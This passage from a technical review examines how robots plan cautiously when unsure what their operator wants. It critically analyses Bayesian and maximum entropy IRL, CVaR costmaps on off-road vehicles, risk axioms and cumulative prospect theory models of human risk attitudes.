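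| | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, informed prior | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of grass | −0.258 | −0.687 | −0.304 |
| Weight of mud | −0.687 | −1.253 | 0 |
| Weight of asphalt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Share of trip in mud, scenario 1 | 20.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| Share of trip in mud, scenario 2 | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Share of trip in mud, scenario 3 | 0% | 0% | 89.9% |
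| Path length, scenario 1 | 335.8 | 343.4 | 327.0 |
| Path length, scenario 2 | 436.0 | 431.0 | 267.2 |
| Path length, scenario 3 | 454.6 | 492.6 | 465.0 |

Maximum entropy IRL left mud at its starting weight of 0, which made mud look better than grass, and the robot drove through it in every scenario. Both Bayesian versions avoided the mud completely in the second and third scenarios. With the uniform prior, this made the trip 63% longer in the second scenario, but in the third the path was slightly shorter than the one through the mud.

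The differences in mud between the informed prior and maximum entropy IRL were statistically significant in all three scenarios. The five runs of each scenario shared a start, a goal and a map, and differed only through mapping errors. The tests show that mapping noise didn't cause the result, but not how often the method would help on other routes.

### Why the cautious rule had no effect

Ellis and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so a terrain needed an uncertainty of at least 0.99 to count as risky. The highest uncertainty in either Bayesian model was 0.981, for mud. The rule therefore never triggered, and every weight the robot used was an ordinary posterior mean. The table confirms this, because the rule would have set mud's weight to −2, the lowest value on the grid.

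The robot avoided mud because a posterior mean of −0.687 replaced the default weight of 0. That mean came mostly from the prior, since none of the drives involved mud. The possible weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5. The prior also excluded combinations in which all three terrains had the same weight. Since asphalt was almost certain to have a weight of 1, grass and mud could not both have that weight. If the remaining combinations were equally likely, the average for mud would be −0.6, which accounts for most of the reported −0.687.

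An unseen terrain therefore gets a weight near the middle of the grid, while a terrain the operator clearly likes gets one near the top. This difference kept the robot on asphalt where it could choose between asphalt and mud, but it would not always keep the robot off unknown terrain. If the drives had shown that the operator strongly dislikes grass, grass would have a weight near −2, and the robot would cross unknown mud to avoid it.

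In the first scenario, the robot did best with the informed prior, spending less than a third as much time in mud as it did with the uniform prior. Its lower weight for mud must also have come from the prior, so the designer had in effect told the robot to expect mud to be bad. That was sensible, but the result is evidence for the designer's judgment more than for the robot's handling of uncertainty.

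A more cautious setting, ε = 0.05, might even have led the robot through more mud. Ellis and colleagues report that this setting would give grass and mud the same weight, −2, under the uniform prior. The robot would then cross a muddy patch whenever that was shorter than going around it on grass. The team didn't drive the robot with these weights.

The simulator also gave the robot the correct terrain label for everything its cameras saw, and the robot mapped each area before planning, so its map always showed which cells were mud. A real vehicle might misclassify mud as wet asphalt.

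### Sixteen cost networks on an all-terrain vehicle

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues used a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle converted for autonomous driving to test a cautious rule that did take effect (*Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, 2023). A laser scanner measures the ground in an 80-metre square around the vehicle and gives each half-metre cell 12 features, such as height, slope and roughness. A neural network turns these features into a cost for each cell. The researchers trained 16 of these networks on about an hour of aggressive human driving, including drives through tall grass and down steep gravel slopes.

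Each training step uses one randomly chosen network and a 7.5-second stretch of the driving. A planner looks for a low-cost path between the start and end of that stretch, using the network's current costs. Maximum entropy IRL then adjusts the costs cell by cell, lowering them where the person drove and raising them where the planner's path went.

On the vehicle, each of the 16 networks gives a cost for every cell, and the system uses CVaR to reduce the 16 costs to one. It does this separately for each cell, so it can overstate the risk of a whole route. The risk setting runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the system averages all 16 costs, at 0.9 it averages the worst tenth, and at −0.9 it averages the best tenth, which makes the vehicle seek out risk.

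Suppose 14 of the 16 networks assign tall grass a cost of 2 per cell and the other two assign it 10. Its cost is then 3 per cell at the neutral setting, 10 at the cautious setting of 0.9, and 2 at −0.9. If every network assigns a trail a cost of 1 per cell, its cost is 1 at all three settings. A cautious vehicle would drive up to ten times as far on the trail to avoid the grass, and a neutral one up to three times as far. Only one or two networks determine the cautious cost of each cell, because a tenth of 16 is 1.6.

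Triest and colleagues compared the three settings with a baseline that treats tall objects as obstacles, whatever they are made of. The course near Pittsburgh was 1.6 kilometres long, with a waypoint every 50 metres. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit something or passed a waypoint without coming within 4 metres of it:

| Costmap | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
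|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric baseline | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Learned, risk-seeking (−0.9) | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Learned, neutral (0) | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, risk-averse (0.9) | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

On the cautious setting, the vehicle had one more intervention than on the neutral one. It also drove 94 metres further and more slowly, which added about 50 seconds, or 11%, to the driving time. Part of the difference in distance could come from the stretches where the safety driver had control, which the table excludes.

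The settings changed how the vehicle drove. With all the learned costmaps, it cut a corner over grass about 15 centimetres high. At one patch of 25-centimetre grass, it took a longer way round on the cautious setting but drove through with the baseline and at least one other setting. On the risk-seeking setting, it crossed even taller grass.

### What the intervention counts support

These results give some support to learning costs from a driver. Triest and colleagues report 57% fewer interventions than the baseline, based on the drop from 7 to 3 in the neutral setting. With so few interventions, chance could explain even this drop. If all four costmaps were equally good and interventions happened at random, the baseline would have had at least 7 of the 18 interventions about 14% of the time.

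Other results make luck a less likely explanation. On recorded drives, the neural networks' paths were 44% closer to the human's than the baseline's. Guaman Castro (2023) also reduced interventions by up to 57% on a large all-terrain vehicle, using a costmap learned from how rough the ride was instead of a driver's choices.

The counts do not support the claim that caution reduces interventions, but the difference between 3 and 4 is far too small to show that caution is useless. The researchers would have needed about 55 drives at each setting to distinguish a true average of 3 interventions per drive from a true average of 4 by the usual statistical standards.

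The baseline's failures suggest that too much caution can cause interventions. One waypoint lay in tall grass, which the baseline treated as an obstacle, so the vehicle never reached the waypoint and the safety driver had to take over. The learned costmaps may have done better partly because they penalized grass less.

The number of interventions is also a poor measure of whether a route suits the operator. The safety driver stepped in for collisions and missed waypoints, but not for routes that somebody would dislike. In the muddy field, if the vehicle got through on the short route, the drive would count as perfect even for an operator with *w* = 12. Planning cautiously when unsure what the operator wants could therefore help her a great deal without changing the number of interventions.

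### Why linear costs hardly reacted to the risk setting

Triest and colleagues also trained ensembles of 16 linear models, which compute a cell's cost as a weighted sum of its features. Changing the risk setting barely altered these models' costmaps, but it did change the costs the neural networks assigned to grass and slopes. The linear models still reproduced human driving nearly as well as the neural networks. Their average distance from the driver's path was 1.85, compared with 1.79 for the best neural networks and 3.22 for the geometric baseline.

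This is because, in maximum entropy IRL, fitting a weighted sum of features normally has a single best answer, so every copy of the model ends up with about the same weights. For the driver who crossed the strip of mud on 6 of 10 trips, the fitted weight of mud was about 0.11. Sixteen linear models would all end up near that weight whether she had made 10 trips or 10,000 at the same crossing rate, whereas a Bayesian posterior would be wide after 10 trips and narrow after 10,000.

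Agreement within a linear ensemble therefore does not show how much evidence there is. A designer who raised the caution setting on such a system would get the same routes and might believe the robot was safer. The predictions of neural networks differ more because training can settle on many different solutions, and they differed on grass and slopes, where a person might also hesitate. But these differences also depend on the random starting points and the order of the training examples, so they are only an indirect measure of uncertainty about what the driver wants.

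### Traffic cones in the snow

Later systems from the same group use richer descriptions of the ground. *Velociraptor* (Triest, Sivaprakasam and colleagues, 2025) combines laser measurements with image features from large pretrained vision networks. The system learned to produce maps of cost, speed and uncertainty from about forty minutes of expert driving, without hand-labelled images. It outperformed several geometric and terrain-labelling methods on recorded data and on a real vehicle at several sites. These comparisons tested the system as a whole, so they don't show how much its use of uncertainty contributed.

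The group's 2026 system, TravSUITE, allows a more direct comparison. Triest and colleagues trained one network on roughly four hours of expert driving in all four seasons. For each cell, the network gives a probability to each of several cost levels, and the planner can take the CVaR of that distribution. A more cautious risk setting raises a cell's cost sharply when the probabilities are spread out, but barely changes it when they are concentrated on one level.

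The network also learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors can't see, which roboticists call inpainting. Its training targets are maps that include later views of the same ground, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

The researchers drove four versions over a snowy course of 1.4 kilometres with vegetation and man-made obstacles. The safety operator intervened before an imminent collision or when the vehicle stopped making progress. Collisions are included in the interventions:

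| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost rule, tuned with IRL | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| TravSUITE with average costs | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| TravSUITE with CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

The last two rows use the same network, so comparing them isolates the effect of caution. The drive with CVaR had no collisions, compared with two in the drive without it, and was 6% slower. If each collision had been equally likely to happen in either drive, both would have happened in the drive without CVaR one time in four, so the counts alone are weak evidence that CVaR prevents collisions. The hand-designed rule also needed only one intervention, though for a collision, and was 16% faster than the cautious version.

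Triest and colleagues' main result is 80% fewer navigation errors. This figure seems to compare the cautious version with the small network, and to count that network's 4 interventions and 1 collision as 5 errors. The collision was one of the interventions, so the reduction is from 4 to 1, or 75%. Much of the reduction probably comes from inpainting, because the small network gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view and drove into a dead end.

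The vehicle's behavior at a row of traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, is more informative than the totals. Using average costs, the vehicle planned a path straight through the cones. CVaR raised their cost enough that the vehicle left the trail and went around them through the grass. This is the clearest case on a real vehicle of caution preventing a mistake with an unfamiliar object. It worked because the network's probabilities for the cones were spread out.

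The network's uncertainty was about what was in view. The operator clearly wanted the vehicle to avoid the cones, so the drive didn't test how well CVaR handles a wrong guess about preferences.

### Learning about the ground by driving on it

A vehicle can sometimes reduce its uncertainty without asking anyone. *SALON* (2024) describes a system that adapts its maps of cost and speed to new surroundings, starting from as little as one hand-made label. In real-world trials, it performed about as well as leading methods trained in advance on 100 to 1,000 times as much data.

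This could shorten the time a vehicle has to be cautious about new terrain. But a vehicle that learns from its own sensors, as Guaman Castro's did from how rough the ride was, learns only how the ground affects the vehicle. It can't learn this way whether the owner minds tyre marks on the lawn.

### Planners that know the objective but not the outcome

Many of the best-known cautious planners for rough ground assume that the objective is known and plan cautiously for uncertainty about the terrain. *STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) applied CVaR to the risk of crossing terrain whose shape the robot knows only imperfectly, and a later paper of the same name (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. In *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map*, Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022)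 learned how fast a robot can cross different ground and turned the range of speeds into a costmap. The same group's *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments* (Cai, Everett and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach to traction, which can differ greatly between patches of ground that look the same. In an outdoor demonstration for *EVORA* (Cai, 2024), a walking robot was less likely to get stuck when it avoided unfamiliar terrain, and a person had to step in when it did not avoid it. *RACER* (2024) uses the CVaR of predicted returns and separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of data, but the missing data concern the returns, not what people want. These studies suggest that caution about slipping and getting stuck can help, but they don't test caution about what an operator wants.

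### Bold and cautious operators on a hillside

Most of these studies treat all drivers as wanting the same thing. In *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used a risk setting to reproduce differences between people. Fifteen operators each drove a small remote-controlled vehicle 15 times across a hillside near Beijing that had shallow ditches and slopes of up to 30 degrees. They could take a direct route over steep ground or a longer one over gentler slopes. The researchers used a questionnaire to sort the operators into aggressive, neutral and conservative groups.

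The system, PATH-Net, has five output branches that share most of one network. Each branch learns a costmap by maximum entropy IRL and a map of recommended speeds from the speeds the operators chose. The branches train on different random samples of the drives, with the three groups equally represented. For each cell, the conservative setting uses the highest of the five costs and the lowest of the five speeds. The neutral setting averages the three highest costs and takes the middle speed. The aggressive setting averages all five costs and takes the highest speed, so its route is planned using the average cost.

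Meng and colleagues held back one operator from each group for the final test and compared the recommended paths with the ones that these people had driven. The table gives the average distance between the two paths for the aggressive and the conservative operator, and the average clearance and speed of the recommendations:

| Setting | Distance from aggressive operator's path | Distance from conservative operator's path | Smallest clearance from obstacles | Recommended speed |
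|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.17 m | 0.58 m | 0.18 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Neutral | 0.31 m | 0.29 m | 0.35 m | 0.68 m/s |
| Conservative | 0.61 m | 0.15 m | 0.62 m | 0.43 m/s |

The researchers also retrained Velociraptor on the same drives and ran it at a single risk setting. Its paths were 0.37 metres from the aggressive operator's and 0.36 metres from the conservative operator's. PATH-Net's paths were closer even at its neutral setting, so some of its advantage came from parts of the design other than the risk setting. The rest came from matching the setting to the operator, which roughly halved the remaining distance.

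Using the wrong setting was worse than making no adjustment. For the aggressive operator, the conservative setting produced paths about twice as far from her own as the neutral setting did, and further from her own than Velociraptor's. The error was about as large when the aggressive setting was used for the conservative operator. By this measure, extra caution is not a safe default when a person's preferences are unknown, although half a metre of unnecessary clearance is a less serious error than hitting a rock.

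Meng and colleagues also report that the conservative setting had the lowest average cost along its path, at 0.14 compared with 0.36 for the aggressive setting. This measure divides the path's cost by the number of points on it, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean a lower total cost, and long detours over easy ground score well. In the muddy field, with the mean weight of 2.1, the long route has the lowest cost per metre (1.00, against 1.11 for the middle route and 1.55 for the short one) but the highest total.

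The results for each group come from a single person, and the vehicle never drove the recommended paths. Operators expected less work with the recommendations, rating the workload at 22.2 out of 100 compared with 34.7 without them. But they all rated the task without recommendations first, and Meng and colleagues caution against attributing the drop to the system.

PATH-Net also uses caution for a different purpose from the planners in the muddy field. Its conservative setting helps because it matches the preference of an operator who keeps her distance from obstacles. A robot that hedges, by contrast, is cautious because it doesn't know which operator it is working for. To test hedging, the researchers would have to hide the questionnaire from the system, have it pick one route for an unknown operator, and then ask each operator how much she minded the route.

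## Who decides how much risk the robot takes

Meng and colleagues first gave operators a questionnaire, which let them match PATH-Net's risk setting to each operator. A robot that hedges also needs a setting that the planning rules don't supply. Someone has to choose λ and the tail fraction for BROIL, the number of standard deviations for Losey and O'Malley's arm, and the threshold at which a robot asks for help. In the muddy field with a 10% tail, whoever sets λ chooses the route, because the robot takes the long route if λ is below about 0.61 and the middle route if it is above.

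### The designer, the operator and the person served

The designer can set how much risk the robot takes in each application. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks a bad path wastes a few minutes, but a self-driving car may injure someone, so the car should be more cautious. The designer may also see failures across a whole fleet, which no single customer can. But one setting may not suit every customer who buys the machine, or every task they use it for.

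An operator on site knows things the designer couldn't, such as whether the vehicle is carrying glass that day. The all-terrain vehicle that Triest and colleagues tested has a risk setting from −1 to 1, which an operator could change before each trip. But it is hard to tell how such a number will affect the route. In the muddy field, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the route unchanged, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.65 changes the whole route. Showing the operator the two routes, with their lengths and metres of mud, would probably help more than offering a numerical setting. However, an operator paid per delivery has a reason to choose speed when other people bear the risk.

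The person the robot serves has a strong claim to decide because she lives with the result. Brown and colleagues describe BROIL's solutions as a family "parameterized by the risk-aversion of the user", which suggests leaving the choice to her. But the robot has to hedge because it doesn't know what she wants, and if she is available to discuss a risk level, she can usually reduce that uncertainty by saying how much she minds mud. The risk may also affect other people. For example, a delivery robot that hurries through a crowd benefits the customer but endangers pedestrians.

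### What axioms can settle

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, look for rules that any sensible measure of risk should obey, whoever picks it. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They propose six axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** If one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger.
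- **Translation invariance.** Adding a certain cost of 10 raises the deposit by 10.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity.** Two tasks together need no larger a deposit than the two tasks separately.
- **Comonotone additivity.** If two costs always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up.
- **Law invariance.** Two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

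Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six, while value at risk fails subadditivity. The mean plus a multiple of the variance, which many roboticists use, satisfies only law invariance. Suppose the muddy field had another route with 100 metres of road and 4 metres of mud. It would cost 102, 108 or 148 under the three candidates, all less than the long route's 150. But its mean plus variance is about 290, while the long route's is 150 because that route's cost never varies. A robot using this measure would take the long route even though the other one has a lower cost for every possible operator.

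The axioms rule out some bad measures but don't pick a risk level. A theorem that Majumdar and Pavone quote from finance shows that the measures satisfying all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs with different tail fractions. Expected cost is the CVaR of a 100% tail, so BROIL's mixture of expected cost and CVaR satisfies the axioms for every λ from 0 to 1.

Another of the theorems they quote gives the designer a way to think about the number. Any measure that satisfies the first four axioms equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR with tail fraction *q*, the set contains every distribution that gives no candidate more than 1/*q* times its posterior probability. With a 25% tail, *w* = 12 can have up to four times its probability of 0.1. The least favourable distribution for the middle route then gives 0.4 to *w* = 12 and 0.6 to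 *w* = 2:

0.4 × 210 + 0.6 × 110 = 150

This is the middle route's CVaR for a 25% tail. A designer who suspects that the posterior understates some candidates' probabilities by a factor of up to four therefore has a reason to choose 25%, though she still has to judge how wrong the posterior might be.

Majumdar and Pavone also assume from the start that all costs are in money. This removes the problem of the missing scale, but a driver's choices between routes don't show how much she would pay to avoid a metre of mud. For a single trip, law invariance makes a one-in-ten chance that the cart sinks equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that the operator hates mud, if the costs are the same. The two risks differ over many trips, so the designer should apply the risk measure to the total cost of all the trips.

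A fixed risk limit can lead a robot to make contradictory decisions during a trip. Suppose a robot accepts a trip only if the worst two-thirds of its possible costs average at most 100. A gate on the way is equally likely to be open or closed. If it is open, the trip costs 100. If it is closed, the cost is 110, 90 or 90 with equal probability, and the worst two average 100. Once at the gate, the robot would accept the trip in either case. At the start, though, the worst four of the six equally likely costs are 110, 100, 100 and 100, which average 102.5, so it refuses to set out. Majumdar and Pavone avoid this by applying the risk measure at each step to the risk that remains afterwards. They acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret, which also makes it harder for an operator or a regulator to set a limit on it.

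### How 82 people chose a route through a shop

Majumdar and Pavone suggest choosing a measure from the permitted family by learning how people evaluate risk in the application, then giving the robot the same measure. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected choices that a designer could use to learn this. They asked 82 people from a university to imagine shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the scenario, each participant had to get from the shop's entrance to the milk and could expect better ratings and tips for being quick.

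The safest of the three paths took 20 minutes and passed at most one sick person, the middle one took 10 minutes and passed one or two, and the riskiest took 5 minutes and passed two or three. Over nine trials in random order, the researchers varied how ill these people were and how likely they were to cough on the shopper. In each trial, participants named their favourite and least favourite path.

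The researchers scored the safest path as 0, the middle one as 0.5 and the riskiest as 1. Participants' favourite paths averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between participants. Individual averages ranged from 0 to 1, so at least one person always chose the safest path and at least one always chose the riskiest. A robot that used the same risk setting for everyone would have suited many participants badly.

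Asking people about themselves didn't help predict their choices. Scores on a general questionnaire about risk-taking had almost no relation to the paths people preferred. Participants also said they gave risk 59% of the weight and time 41%, yet on average they leaned towards the quick, risky path. Suresh and colleagues suggest that questionnaires about navigation might work better.

They also compared three models of how people judge risk. Expected risk fitted worst, with an average deviation of 0.4, and nobody followed it on all nine trials. CVaR averaged 0.3, and a psychological model called cumulative prospect theory fitted best, at 0.2. The researchers measured how far each person was from an expected-risk pattern, a risk-averse pattern and a risk-insensitive pattern. They scored CVaR by the closer of the first two and prospect theory by the closest of all three, because earlier theoretical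 work had shown that it can represent all three. This scoring meant that CVaR could not fit worse than expected risk, and prospect theory could not fit worse than either. Taken alone, the risk-insensitive pattern fitted about as well as the risk-averse one.

The spread of choices is the more useful result, though it comes from an online survey of people aged 21 to 32, most of them in engineering. The participants were also choosing paths for themselves, and someone who would hurry past a coughing stranger might still want a robot to keep its distance.

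### Cumulative prospect theory

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to describe how people choose between uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. People also give rare events more weight than their probability warrants, and likely events less. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated:

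value of a gain *x* = *x*^0.88

value of a loss *x* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

weight of a probability *p* = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a crowded aisle. With probability 0.95 this saves its owner 10 seconds. With probability 0.05 the robot bumps into a trolley, which she minds as much as a delay of 100 seconds. On average she gains:

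0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

In CPT, the probability of 0.05 has a weight of 0.111 and the probability of 0.95 a weight of 0.793. The gain of 10 has a value of 7.59 and the loss of 100 a value of −129.5:

0.793 × 7.59 − 0.111 × 129.5 ≈ −8.4

The model predicts that she will refuse the shortcut. Loss aversion alone would change the answer, since 9.5 − 2.25 × 5 = −1.75, and so would the changed probabilities alone.

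### Disliking an outcome or disliking the risk of it

A robot that watches her refuse can overestimate how much she dislikes bumps. If it assumes that she weighs outcomes strictly by their probability, it must infer that she considers a bump at least as bad as a 190-second delay, because 0.05 × 190 = 9.5. If it later has to choose between a certain bump and a 150-second detour, it will take the detour, although she would have preferred the bump. A CVaR planner could make this worse by adding caution to weights that already include hers.

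Tung and colleagues tested for this confusion in their simulation of a robot among pedestrians. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times and measured five features of each run: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and the number of collisions. All the artificial users had the same true weights for these features and differed only in how they dealt with uncertainty. The risk-sensitive users followed CPT, either with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values or with a stronger version that counted losses three times as much as gains.

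One learner assumed strict weighing, and the other estimated the CPT settings along with the weights. Over five random seeds, the CPT learner's regret with both kinds of CPT user kept falling as it received more comparisons. The other learner's regret stayed higher, so more data did not make up for the wrong assumption. With users who weighed outcomes strictly, the CPT learner did worse, probably because it had to estimate extra settings that provided no benefit.

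These results show that the confusion can occur, but not how common it is among real people, since each learner did best with users built on its own assumptions. A designer could reduce the confusion by asking first about guaranteed outcomes. The robot's owner could say how long a delay she would accept to avoid a bump that was sure to happen, and her answer of 100 seconds wouldn't depend on how she treats small probabilities. Her choices between uncertain outcomes would then show her attitude to risk.

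### Predicting a cautious partner

A robot can also use a person's attitude to risk to predict what she will do, without adopting that attitude itself. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They could stop and pay a fine for returning the car late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people stopped. A model based on CPT predicted this more accurately than one that assumed people usually pick the option with the best average outcome. When the chance of a red light was 95%, stopping was the better choice, and the two models did about equally well.

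In another task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. In a 2021 workshop version of Kwon and colleagues' paper, 84% of 50 people online chose the stable tower. Ten others then built towers with a real arm. With the standard model, the arm predicted that people would build the unstable tower and often reached for a cup the person wanted. With the CPT model, it got in the way less, and people finished sooner.

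Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, but the unstable one had an expected value of only 21 points, so people who chose the stable tower gave up just one point on average. With Tversky and Kahneman's values, the model would predict that people choose the unstable tower, because it would give the 20% chance of success a weight of 26%. Kwon and colleagues got their accurate predictions by fitting the model's settings to participants' choices, which supports their warning that a robot with little data could overfit such a model. They also distinguish their method from making a robot risk-averse all the time. The arm helped a cautious person by predicting her choices, and its own planning was not risk-averse.

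### Three objectives in a simulated crowd

Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, gave the robot itself a human-like attitude to risk. Their simulated robot had to cross a space with ten pedestrians who couldn't see it. It earned reward for progress and lost a little for each unit of time, and a collision ended the run. The researchers first trained a neural network to maximise average reward, then retrained its last layer for one of three objectives and tested each version 5,000 times. The third column gives the reward that only 1% of runs fell below:

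| Objective | Average reward | Worst 1% threshold | Reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |
| CPT | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |

The CPT robot moved a little more slowly than the one trained for average reward and reached the goal more often. The CVaR robot's worst rewards were higher, as intended, but it hardly ever reached the goal. The reward function may explain why. It had no penalty for a collision beyond the loss of future progress, so the lowest rewards came from long runs that made no progress. An early collision limits how low the reward can fall. The CVaR robot therefore had little reason to avoid hitting people, and its runs were the shortest of the three.

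The comparison gives CPT only weak support. The robot trained for average reward should have had the highest average, but the CPT robot's was higher, so the retraining apparently hadn't found the best behaviour for average reward. With 11 to 15 pedestrians, the CPT robot still succeeded more often (24.0% against 18.8%), but the threshold for its worst 1% of outcomes was lower (−0.123 against −0.066). Markowitz and colleagues also had to choose CPT's reference point, and they tied the acceptable time to the robot's progress because otherwise the robot could have scored well by running quickly into a pedestrian.

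More recent planners use CVaR for the movements of people and obstacles. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next few steps, estimates the uncertainty of those predictions, and uses CVaR to regulate how the robot learns to move. Its objective is fixed: the robot has to reach its goal efficiently within safety limits. *RCSP* does something similar for moving obstacles in general, scoring each command by:

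average progress − risk weight × CVaR of the danger

The designer sets the tail fraction and the risk weight in advance. In 60 simulated runs through bottlenecks, the full planner always reached the goal, while a version that used average danger instead of CVaR had one collision. Without a separate filter that blocks unsafe commands, the CVaR planner succeeded in only 18% of runs, so most of the safety came from the filter. Both planners guard against surprises in how others move but consider only one possible objective.

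*DiffCVaR* (2026) criticises fixed risk levels because a setting cautious enough for a dense crowd can make a robot too hesitant. It trains a policy that chooses the risk level and the safety margin during the trip. The designer still decides how to trade speed against safety, because the policy learns from a reward that the designer wrote.

### Whether the robot should copy the person

The argument for copying a person's attitude to risk is strongest when that person bears the risk. A shopper who prefers 5 minutes among sick people to 20 minutes away from them is the one who may fall ill, and a robot that always took her the long way would overrule her. Many people seem to want robots to adapt to them. In the shop study, 69 of the 82 participants wanted a robot to know how they plan their paths. Extra caution can also be a poor fit, as it was for the aggressive operator in Meng and colleagues'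 test.

One objection is that some of what CPT describes looks like error. If the owner of the shopping robot gives a 5% risk a weight of 11% because she misjudges how often bumps happen, a robot that knows the true rate would serve her better by using it. Markowitz and colleagues allow that imitating people could be a "mere stepping stone" to better ways of handling risk. Correcting such errors can make a robot bolder as well as more careful. The drivers at the yellow light, for example, stopped too often for their own good. Loss aversion is harder to dismiss as error, because the owner may really mind a loss more than she would enjoy an equal gain. A designer could keep her loss aversion and use the true probabilities, in which case the robot would still refuse the shortcut, with a value of −1.75.

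A better reason for the robot to be more careful than its owner is that other people share the risk. Her willingness to hurry doesn't justify endangering someone else's child. A regulator could set a minimum level of caution towards bystanders and let her choose any level above it. Majumdar and Pavone expect that regulators may one day require approved risk measures, much as banking supervisors replaced value at risk with CVaR in 2014. But a common minimum can't suit every site, and if it is too strict, robots may block doorways that people need.

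Copying people's attitudes to risk also doesn't settle how cautious a robot should be when it is unsure what its operator wants. When she drives through mud herself, she knows how much she minds it, so her driving doesn't show how she would want a robot to act when it has to guess. The studies of shoppers, drivers and cup stackers measured attitudes to coughs, red lights and falling towers, but not to a robot that misjudges people's wishes. A designer who applied Tversky and Kahneman's values to the muddy field, with the long route as the reference point, would get a value of about 8 for the middle route and −40 for the short one. The robot would take the middle route, just as it would if it planned for the mean objective, so an operator who loathes mud would be no better protected.
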